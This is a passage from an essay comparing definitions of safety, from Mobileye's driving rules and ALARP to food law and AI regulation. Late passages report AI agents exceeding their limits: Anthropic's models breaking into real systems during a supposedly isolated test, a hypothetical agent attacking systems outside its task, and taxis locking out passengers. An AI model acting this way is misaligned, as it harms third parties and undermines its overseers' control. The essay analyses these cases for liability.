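Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues replace absolute safety with the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who prepared for the worst that everyone else might do could never set off, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about each other. In RSS, these assumptions have numerical values.

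The paper sets three goals for its rules. They should match how people interpret the law, they should allow a car to drive normally, and engineers should be able to prove that a car follows them. The second goal excludes some rules that sound careful, such as allowing a car to change lanes only when the gap is so large that nobody else has to adjust their speed. In busy traffic, a car following that rule would wait forever and hold up everyone behind it.

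RSS formalises five rules:

1. Stay far enough back never to run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in dangerously close to other cars.
3. Wait for others to give way, even when you have priority.
4. Take extra care where you can't see well.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The third rule means a green light doesn't entitle a car to drive into somebody stuck in the junction. The fifth means a car may not let a crash happen just because the other driver is in the wrong. Mobileye's *Paving the way toward safer roads for all* explains that a car may break traffic law to escape a collision, for instance by crossing a solid line. But it may not escape one collision by causing another that looks milder, since there could be a baby in the back seat of the car it hits.

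### How far behind is safe

The first rule requires a safe distance. The worst case is that the front car brakes hard, the rear car takes a moment to react and may even be speeding up at the time, and then both brake until they stop. The safe distance is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car must then brake by at least b_r. The formula assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_f.

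Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car accelerates by at most 3 m/s². It then brakes by at least 4 m/s², while the front car brakes by at most 8 m/s². The safe distance is

15 + 0.375 + 124.03 − 56.25 ≈ 83 metres.

When the cars are closer than this, the situation is dangerous, and the rear car must make a proper response. For the first half-second it may do anything except accelerate at more than 3 m/s². After that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe.

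A car that always responds properly never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. The proof is by induction:

1. The rear car may set off only when the distance is safe, so it starts in a safe situation.
2. While the distance stays safe there is no collision, because the cars have to come too close before they can touch.
3. If the distance becomes unsafe, it was safe a moment earlier. A safe distance is by definition long enough for the proper response to work, so the rear car either restores it or stops without a collision.
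4. If the distance is safe again, the argument returns to step 2. If the rear car has stopped, it waits until the distance is safe, and the argument again returns to step 2.

This proof deals with the butterfly effects that were a problem for the broad definition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worried that an innocent-looking manoeuvre might lead, much later, to a crash that was the car's fault. With RSS, the car only has to be able to complete one emergency response from where it is now. If it can always do that, it doesn't need to look further ahead to avoid causing a crash.

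The RSS proof allows for the possibility that cars come too close to each other, and covers what they do next. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore overstates RSS by describing it as a demonstration that a car's planning decisions never lead to a dangerous situation.

The same method works with many cars, because a car can calculate its response to each of the others separately and follow the strictest limit. The rules must be chosen so that these responses don't conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever somebody approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. RSS handles sideways movement in a similar way. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and whichever distance became unsafe last determines the response. For example, a car that drifts too close to one in the next lane has to stop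 drifting.

A driver or machine is responsible for an accident if it did not respond properly. If everyone responds properly, there are no collisions, a result the 2017 paper calls "utopia". A follow-up, *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019), proposed using a mathematical safety model in all modern cars to prevent almost all accidents.

### One number between driving and paralysis

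The guarantee assumes a limit on how hard the front car can brake. If the front car might stop instantly, the last term of the formula disappears and the safe distance rises from 83 to about 139 metres. The rear car then has to treat every car ahead as stationary, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally, according to the 2017 paper.

If cars are five metres long and travel at 30 m/s, a lane can carry about 1,200 of them an hour with gaps of 83 metres, but only about 750 with gaps of 139 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that motorway drivers at this speed often keep much less than 45 metres. If a car left even 83 metres, other drivers would move into the gap, and the car would have to fall back each time.

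Assuming the front car has weaker brakes shortens the required gap but makes the guarantee less reliable. Slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, list the maximum braking of six car models, from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3, all above the 8 m/s² in the example. If the Porsche braked fully 83 metres ahead, a rear car that braked only at the required minimum would hit it at about 13 m/s. The rear car would have followed every rule, and under RSS the Porsche would be responsible for braking too hard.

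The safe distance also depends on the road surface. The 2017 paper allows different values for wet roads, ice and snow, but somebody has to choose them, and the car has to determine which apply. The table shows how changing one part of the example affects the safe distance.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 83 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 139 m |
| The front car may brake like the Porsche | 104 m |
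| The rear car brakes by at least 8 m/s² | 21 m |
| A wet road halves both cars' braking | 151 m |
| Ice halves the rear car's braking only | 207 m |

Ice under the rear car is an especially awkward case because the rear car has to guarantee its own braking, while the front car's braking is only an assumption. If the rear car doesn't detect the ice, it keeps 83 metres when it needs 207, and it fails to meet the guarantee without having made a bad decision.

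Promising to brake harder shortens the gap to 21 metres, but the car must then be ready to brake violently. In the tests reported in *The Safety Shell* (2023), a paper on backup systems for automated cars, RSS interventions required braking at 8 m/s², and the RSS system could not keep the car available in any test where an object stayed in front of it. *SafetyNet* (2021) added a different safety layer, a fallback for a learned driving policy. It cut simulated collisions by 95%, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5%.

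Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that setting these numbers means trading caution against usefulness, and they want regulators to do it. The proof then shows that a car is safe given those numbers, and the regulator is responsible for whether they are reasonable.

### Thirty billion miles

The obvious alternative to the rules is to count deaths. According to the 2017 paper, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the public would accept machines only if they were a thousand times safer, with one fatal accident per billion hours. A billion hours is 30 billion miles at an average of 30 miles an hour.

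Even that distance would not be enough to establish the rate. A system whose true rate is one fatal accident per billion hours still has about a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take about three billion hours, or 90 billion miles, without a fatal accident. The calculation is the same as for the number of simulated runs a person has to approve. A thousand taxis each driving 200 miles a day would need more than 1,200 years to cover that distance. Changing even one line of the planning software would mean starting the test again.

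The argument is weaker when the target is modest. The same taxis could show in about 15 months that they were no worse than human drivers, if they had no fatal accidents. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the distance needed at tens of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the target. Miles on empty roads are weak evidence of safety whatever the target. The 2017 paper makes the same criticism of counting disengagements, the moments when a human safety driver has to take over, because a company can keep that number low by testing where driving is easy.

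Simulators don't solve the problem either. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's accident rate almost perfectly. A new policy might do something so odd, with a probability of one in 100 million, that it confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator could easily leave out the drivers' reaction, since the old policy never provoked it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the car. This is a serious objection to their own later proposal to certify a learner by its behaviour in a simulator.

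RSS avoids the mileage problem only for decisions. A car that doesn't see a lorry can't respond to it properly, so sensing still has to be validated statistically. Mobileye addresses this by using several kinds of sensor. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, considers a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), each with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the failures are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about three times in a million. But independence is a strong assumption, since one snowstorm could affect all three.

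### Who decides what is reasonable

IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has taken on part of the job that the 2017 paper gave to regulators. It issued IEEE 2846-2022 in April 2022. According to IEEE's working group, the standard sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider in certain scenarios. It does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

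The group has since added two documents, listed in a status report (IEEE, 2026). IEEE 3321, from April 2025, is a guide to applying the standard. It covers how to recognise which scenarios apply, update the assumptions as a scene unfolds, and find suitable values for them. Amendment 2846a, from May 2026, adds more scenarios and road users. The eight companies with a vote in the group include Waymo, Nvidia and Uber, but not Mobileye.

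Mobileye went further with its own cars. On 26 November 2024, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, announced two requirements:

- the average time between failures must be at least as long as for human drivers;
- the system must eliminate unreasonable risk, and its maker must be open about where reasonable risk ends.

The first requirement is far looser than the thousandfold improvement of 2017, and a fleet could plausibly demonstrate it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider it insufficient because human statistics include people who drive drunk or send text messages. People also expect a driver to cope with events too rare to affect the average. In a January 2025 talk, summarised in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond" / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, Shashua gave the example of a baby lying on the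 road. This happens so seldom that a car that never stopped for a baby could still have an excellent record. Mobileye counts such a failure to stop as an unreasonable risk, but counts two tyres going flat at once as a reasonable one. Both events are extremely rare, so rarity alone can't explain the distinction. A plausible explanation is that any careful driver would stop for the baby, while hardly anyone could be blamed for losing control on two flat tyres.

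The technical paper behind the announcement is by Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and three colleagues. According to aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the maker has to disclose both the boundary between the two kinds of risk and the method for staying within it. Disclosure lets outsiders object to the boundary, but it doesn't show that the boundary is in the right place. Mobileye (2026) reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended its safety management system in March 2026. That recommendation covers how the company manages safety and doesn't settle which risks the public should accept.

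Mobileye also aims for zero failures in driving decisions, but it doesn't count a collision as a failure if the car followed the rules. On a residential street with parked cars on both sides, the safest car would crawl along in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out. Nobody drives like that, so the rules allow a higher speed. If a child does appear and the car hits them, the car may have driven exactly as the rules required, and a company could then truthfully report zero failures even though a child was injured.

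### A robotaxi in front of a fire engine

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Koopman and the legal scholar Widen argue that neither blame nor average risk is an adequate basis for safety. They begin with incidents involving automated cars on public roads.

San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Often the car had stopped because it could not handle the situation safely. Braking is usually the proper response, and a stationary car doesn't hit anyone, so these stops would probably comply with RSS. Nobody has shown definitively that the delays injured anyone, but blocking a fire engine puts people at risk.

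In another case, a different vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit them. The other driver may well bear most of the blame for the first impact. But after stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath. The company presented this as a freak event. Koopman and Widen reply that a vehicle should not move until it has located the person it just hit. They warn that blaming somebody else to avoid changing anything is unlikely to prevent the next accident.

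Average risk can also fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose 100 people die on a city's roads each year, 20 of them pedestrians. Automated cars halve the total to 50 but double pedestrian deaths to 40, and those pedestrians may never have ridden in one of the cars. Koopman and Widen use a hypothetical case of this kind to argue that a system can reduce total harm and still be unacceptable. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, discusses a related objection, that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

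Koopman and Widen propose that a system is acceptably safe if it meets a set of constraints, which come from everyone it might affect. The constraints can include a limit on total risk, limits on particular patterns of harm, and legal or ethical rules. They count any adverse outcome as a "loss", including harm to society at large, and write that "allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred".

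This definition of loss is nearly as broad as the definition of alignment failure that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected. Koopman and Widen even list robotaxis that draw passengers away from safer public transport among their safety problems. But they call a system unsafe only if it breaks a constraint, not whenever it causes a loss. Whether the definition is too broad therefore depends on which constraints are chosen. The taxi fleet that puts drivers out of work wouldn't count as unsafe for that reason if no constraint covered unemployment, but a constraint against causing any social harm would again make nearly every technology unsafe.

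Koopman and Widen's proposal is closer to RSS than it first appears. They suggest simple rules, such as pulling out of the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, and don't expect engineers to analyse every effect on a city. Engineers could add that rule to the five in RSS, but they could not have written a rule in advance for every incident on the list, which also includes a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Koopman and Widen therefore want safety engineering to continue throughout a vehicle's life, with new rules added as new problems appear.

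### Where there is no traffic code

RSS can be applied where there are no lanes, such as in a car park. This involves calculating the paths each car might take and checking whether the cars could still avoid each other by braking. It requires a limit on how sharply other cars can turn and accelerate, and a response that a car can carry out along its own path whatever surrounds it.

Responsibility is harder to assign without rules about who has priority. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb too close to an approaching car for it to stop. If the pedestrian has a red light at a crossing, the car is not responsible under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). On a typical residential street, where pedestrians have priority, the car is responsible because it should have been driving slowly enough to avoid a collision. The speeds and distances could be identical in both cases, so who was responsible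 depends on traffic law and local custom.

Even a full set of rules can leave no one clearly responsible for an accident. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle that the following car couldn't see. The following car can't swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. It isn't responsible, because it was entitled to rely on the driver ahead keeping a safe distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such an accident may have no clear culprit.

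Traffic law also sets a standard that a machine can't learn by copying people. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz use the term "AV alignment" for the problem that a car trained to imitate drivers does what is common rather than what is correct. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so the car learns to do the same. Koopman and Widen report a US recall of a system whose makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The law requires a full stop, so this is clearly wrong however many people do it.

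For some AI agents, people can write something like a traffic code. If an agent is told to attack only the systems named in a task and attacks others, it is responsible for what follows, whatever it believed about its surroundings. Such rules are harder to write for a chatbot, because it has no safe default comparable to a car's braking. Even refusing to answer could do serious harm if the user may be having a heart attack. With a recommender that narrows a reader's interests over several months, there may be no moment when the situation becomes dangerous, so the inductive proof has no starting point.

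Without a complete code, courts decide case by case what reasonable care required. According to the 2017 paper, these decisions gradually make the meaning of the duty of care clearer. A court could do the same for chatbots, but only after somebody had been harmed, and no engineer could prove in advance that a system would meet a standard judges had not yet worked out.

A code also covers only the harms that its authors had in mind. The imaginary taxis that locked out their passengers could still obey all five rules of RSS, keeping their distance, giving way and never causing a crash, because the rules don't require a taxi to carry anyone.

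## Counting only risk above a tolerable level

A car can obey every rule of the road and still be too dangerous to sell, for instance if its battery tends to catch fire while parked. An inspector can judge that danger from how likely a fire is and how much damage it would do, without finding out who was responsible for a fire or what goal the car's software was pursuing. A definition of "unsafe" can rest on those two quantities alone. Most technology still counts as safe under this definition, because it covers only risk above the level that people accept.

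### What engineers mean by "safe"

The usual wording comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide in which two international standards bodies advise people who write safety standards. It has four parts:

- harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment;
- risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity;
- tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society";
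- safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

ISO/IEC agree with the 2020 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that every product has hazards but, unlike the paper, don't conclude that every product is therefore unsafe. They say it is a misunderstanding to think that "safe" means protected from all hazards. They also advise against using the word where it adds nothing, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

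The definition of harm already excludes some of what the broad definition of alignment failure covers. A driver who loses a job to a robotaxi suffers no injury or property damage, so the job loss doesn't count. Injuries in the unrest that follows would count. The combustion engine's effect on the climate would also count, so whether the engine is safe depends on how much of that effect people accept.

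Acceptance is a weak point in the definition. For decades people accepted lead in petrol, partly because few of them knew what it did to children. Read literally, the definition counts leaded petrol as safe in 1950 and unsafe later, although the petrol was the same. ISO/IEC ask standards writers to review the tolerable level as knowledge and technology improve, which eventually corrects such errors. The definition would be better if it counted acceptance only where people know roughly what they are accepting.

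To apply the definition, an assessor identifies who will use the product, including children and others at greater risk, and how they will use it. These uses include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the supplier didn't intend but which can result from readily predictable behaviour, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. The assessor then lists the hazards from installation to disposal, estimates each risk and reduces any that are too high. A safer design comes first, then guards, then instructions, which are last because people may not follow them.

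Khlaaf adapts a grid from a US military standard to rate AI risks. The grid has four grades of severity and five of frequency, and each hazard goes into one of its 20 cells. For example, a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few images of people with darker skin may mistake their cancers for something harmless. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, which means critical severity and probable frequency. The rating would be the same whether the fault was a bug, bad data or a misaligned goal.

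### What it is worth spending to prevent an explosion

A grid ranks risks but doesn't show when to stop reducing them. British law sets a stopping point by requiring employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, the Court of Appeal explained that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may stop only when the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

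UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views circulated by an association of pipeline operators, works through a case between those extremes. A chemical plant will run for 25 years. Each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240. The benefit of removing the risk completely is

number of people × value per person × yearly probability × years.

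| Harm prevented | People | Value per person | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injuries | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injuries | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | 260 | | £8,200 |

An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would justify spending up to £8,200. Because the legal test is gross disproportion between cost and benefit, the assessor multiplies the benefit by a factor, which here is unlikely to exceed 10. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £82,000. It would have to install a £60,000 pressure-relief system that removed the risk, but probably not a £500,000 one.

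The value per death is a benchmark for small reductions in risk spread over many people, not a price for anybody's life. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* distinguishes it from what a court would award for a real death. The pipeline association's current guide, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), uses at least £2.5 million. At that value, reducing the risk of the 20 deaths would by itself justify spending up to £125,000.

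The factor is a matter of judgement, and the courts have never said what should determine it. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

The calculation applies only between two limits. HSE regards a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and usually asks only for cheap and obvious improvements. It regards a risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A worker whom the explosion would certainly kill runs a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is between the two limits. The risk from the toast that might burn down a neighbour's house is far below the lower limit, and a doorstop adds no risk.

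These limits prevent paralysis over small risks, but HSE admits that the upper ones "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing on land, and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit for workers. Public concern often matters more than these limits. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began to license commercial adventure activities, although such deaths had been rare.

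Limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people are exposed. Suppose an AI product exposes each of 100 million users to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. Nobody's risk is above the lower limit, yet about 100 people would die each year. HSE therefore also considers societal risk, the chance that one event kills many people. For major industrial sites, it treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

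A fall in average risk can also hide a rise in risk for some people. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical city where automated cars halve road deaths overall but double pedestrian deaths. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells inspectors to consider hypothetical people at greatest risk. If a safety measure shifts risk onto someone else, inspectors should subtract the added risk from the measure's benefits. An inspector who followed this advice could not approve the cars based only on the city's total road deaths.

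Even a plant that meets all these tests may explode. HSE says that accidents will sometimes happen even when the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Under this definition, an incident report gives the assessor a reason to check whether the estimated probability was right, but it doesn't establish that the system was unsafe.

### Cancer at any dose

American food law has had a zero-risk rule since 1958, when Congress passed a law requiring food additives to be safe. A clause named after Representative James Delaney added that no additive is safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The clause does not mention dose or probability, so in the notation of the broad definition, it sets the tolerance δ to zero.

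At first this affected few products, because chemists in the 1950s could seldom find residues much below one part per million. Later instruments could find parts per billion, then parts per trillion. If a pesticide left five parts per billion in tomato paste, a 1950s laboratory would miss it. Once a laboratory with instruments a thousand times as sensitive found the residue, the paste would become illegal, even though people were eating no more of the pesticide than before. Wider animal testing also kept adding to the list of substances found to cause tumours.

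Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts stopped them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to allow two dyes in cosmetics, and estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of them at 1 in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a matching Delaney clause for colourings allowed no exception, however small the risk. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court reached the same conclusion about pesticide residues in processed food.

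The clause also failed to exclude some larger risks. In *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), the US National Research Council described what it called the Delaney paradox, in which the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones that regulators had approved under looser standards.

In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause and replaced its zero-risk standard with "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure". "Aggregate" means that regulators add up exposure from food, drinking water and the home, so the new test is stricter than the old one in that respect. The Delaney Clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for the food dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats by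 a mechanism that the FDA says does not occur in humans.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about workplaces in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene case). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million in workplace air to one. OSHA assumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe, so it chose the lowest level that industry could feasibly reach. Four of the nine justices, in an opinion by Justice Stevens, wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. They said OSHA first had to show that the existing level posed a significant risk. A fifth justice voted to strike down the new limit for a different reason.

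Stevens gave two figures as guidance. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. OSHA later estimated the risk from benzene, found it significant, and in 1987 imposed the same limit of one part per million.

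California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any chemical on a state list. It exempts exposures that pose no significant risk, which for cancer means at most one extra case per 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. But the business has to prove that it qualifies for the exemption, and private groups can sue. Posting a sign is much cheaper than a study and a lawsuit, so businesses post warnings even when the risk may be below the threshold.

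Roasting coffee beans, for example, creates acrylamide, which is on the list. In 2010 a campaign group sued Starbucks and other sellers for failing to warn their customers, and in 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that the sellers had not proved their case for an exemption. Some shops had already put up cancer warnings. By then the World Health Organization's cancer agency had reviewed the research on coffee drinkers and found inadequate evidence that coffee causes cancer. State regulators responded with a rule, in effect since October 2019, that chemicals created by roasting or brewing coffee pose no significant cancer risk. They relied on studies of people who drank coffee, although the lawsuit was about acrylamide alone.

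### A car that may endanger nobody

The same problem has turned up in some rules for automated driving. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) reviewed UN, EU, British and German rules and found wording that treats safety as absolute only in the German ones, and even there only in part.

The German regulation says that automated vehicles must not endanger anyone's life or limb. The authorities must withdraw a permit if they can't rule out such a danger. If a car has entered its minimal-risk state, for instance by pulling over, and is still a hazard to traffic, somebody must remove it from the road immediately. Nolte and colleagues point out that minimal risk is still some risk, so this rule contradicts itself. Read literally, the strict passages would forbid automated driving altogether.

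Other passages of the same regulation are less strict. One allows danger up to the general level of risk in local traffic, so a car may be as dangerous as an average human driver. Another requires evidence that the car is safer than cars with human drivers. An engineer can't tell which target applies. According to Nolte and colleagues, companies have to spend time and effort resolving such questions with regulators and may still need a court ruling, which can delay the cars unnecessarily. They infer this from the regulation's wording and don't measure any actual delay.

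The UN and EU rules require freedom from unreasonable risk, and compare the car with a competent and careful human driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for an "acceptably safe standard", at least as high as that of careful and competent drivers. None of these rules defines safety or risk, so it is unclear whether they cover anything beyond physical injury. The British act also mentions inconvenience to the public, which could cover robotaxis that get in the way of fire engines, and perhaps a fleet that locks out its passengers.

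### Where AI law draws the line

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines risk in almost the same words as ISO/IEC. Companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

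The act limits the risks a provider must look for to those arising from the system's intended purpose or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended purpose is the use described in the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse includes whatever may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, AI or otherwise. If the act covered only the intended purpose, a company could escape most of its duties by describing its product narrowly. For example, the maker of a chatbot that people obviously use for therapy could label it as entertainment.

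Providers must report a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The OECD's monitor required that the malfunction "directly led" to the harm. The EU adds "indirectly", which includes more remote consequences, so a death in a riot over robotaxis might in principle qualify. The reporting duty is still manageable because lost jobs are not on the list of harms, and a provider has to report only once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one.

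California chose a much higher threshold. Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

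- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A combustion engine, a cattle farm or a taxi fleet that causes unrest merely by working well could not meet this definition, because the law requires one of a list of mechanisms as well as a minimum level of harm. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so a chatbot whose bad advice killed one person in each of 500 towns would stay below the threshold. The figure of 50 deaths is the same as HSE's for industrial sites, but HSE adds a frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year, while California's law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The law can be vague about probability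 because it doesn't ban risky models. It mainly requires developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks, and to report certain incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further. It set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. If the harm came about through someone else's decision, a developer was responsible only if its own conduct was a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely.

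Europe's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

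The test is what people are entitled to expect, which is a better standard than what they do expect, because customers may expect too little of a product they know is shoddy or too much of one they have seen advertised. Under the directive, a product is also not defective merely because a better one exists, so ordinary progress doesn't make older products unsafe. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely economic loss, so a pedestrian injured by a robotaxi could claim but a driver who lost work to it could not.

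### Agents without intentions

None of these legal tests requires knowing what an AI system wanted. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, legal scholars at Yale, defend that approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on a person's state of mind. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a senator, there may be no such state of mind, either in the program or at the company. A company could then escape liability by replacing employees with software.

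Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge AI by objective standards, which the law already uses when courts can't or won't inquire into a person's actual intent. A court can treat an agent as if it intended the reasonable consequences of its actions, or ask whether the conduct showed reasonable care. Either way, the duty falls on the people and companies that design and use the system, and replacing a human agent with a program should not lower the standard they have to meet.

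A court applying this approach to the break-ins by Anthropic's models could decide who should pay by asking whether a careful person with the same evidence would have gone ahead, and whether Anthropic took reasonable care to keep a supposedly isolated test off the internet. Much of the investigation would be unnecessary for that decision, because the court wouldn't need to establish whether Mythos 5 believed its target was real.

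The premise that AI has no intentions is open to dispute, since Ward and colleagues define intention in a way that a program can satisfy. But the legal argument works without that premise, because courts can't reliably establish a model's intentions, and Anthropic's own researchers had difficulty doing so. The company can't use an objective standard to work out how to prevent the next break-in, because that depends greatly on whether the model was mistaken or making excuses.

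A system can do what its designers wanted and still hurt people. Khlaaf therefore objects that some developers call a system aligned with human values because they have put a person somewhere in the process, and overlook further safety measures. An inspector should not accept evidence of alignment in place of a risk assessment.

A risk assessment also cannot replace a definition of misalignment. A corroded gas pipe may pose a risk far above the tolerable level, but nobody would call it misaligned.

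### When nobody can estimate the probability

The chemical plant's assessor could start from a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, but for many of the harms people fear most from AI, nobody has a figure like that. If an accident with an AI system would kill a million people, then at £2.5 million per death, preventing it is worth £2.5 million a year if its yearly probability is 1 in a million, and £25 billion a year if it is 1 in 100. Informed people could believe either probability. HSE's usual remedy is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different assumptions to see whether the answer changes. UKOPA's checklist refers to inputs that may be wrong by a factor of three or more, while the two estimates here differ by a factor of 10,000.

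Khlaaf explains why the usual ways of estimating the probability of failure don't work for machine learning. Mechanical parts wear out at random, so engineers can test many of them and measure how often they break. Software fails systematically, meaning the same conditions trigger the same fault every time. Software engineers therefore rely less on failure rates and more on rigorous design and checking, with stricter methods for more dangerous uses. This works because a program's design largely determines what it does. A machine-learning system's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so Khlaaf regards both estimating and reducing its probability of failure as open problems.

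One response to uncertainty is to give more weight to severity. As uncertainty grows, HSE asks for stricter measures, especially where the harm might be irreversible or affect future generations. UKOPA likewise advises that uncertainty about a measure's benefit is no reason to do nothing. This approach is sensible in moderation, but taken to the extreme it would repeat the problem with the Delaney Clause, condemning any technology for which somebody can describe a possible catastrophe, even without laboratory evidence.

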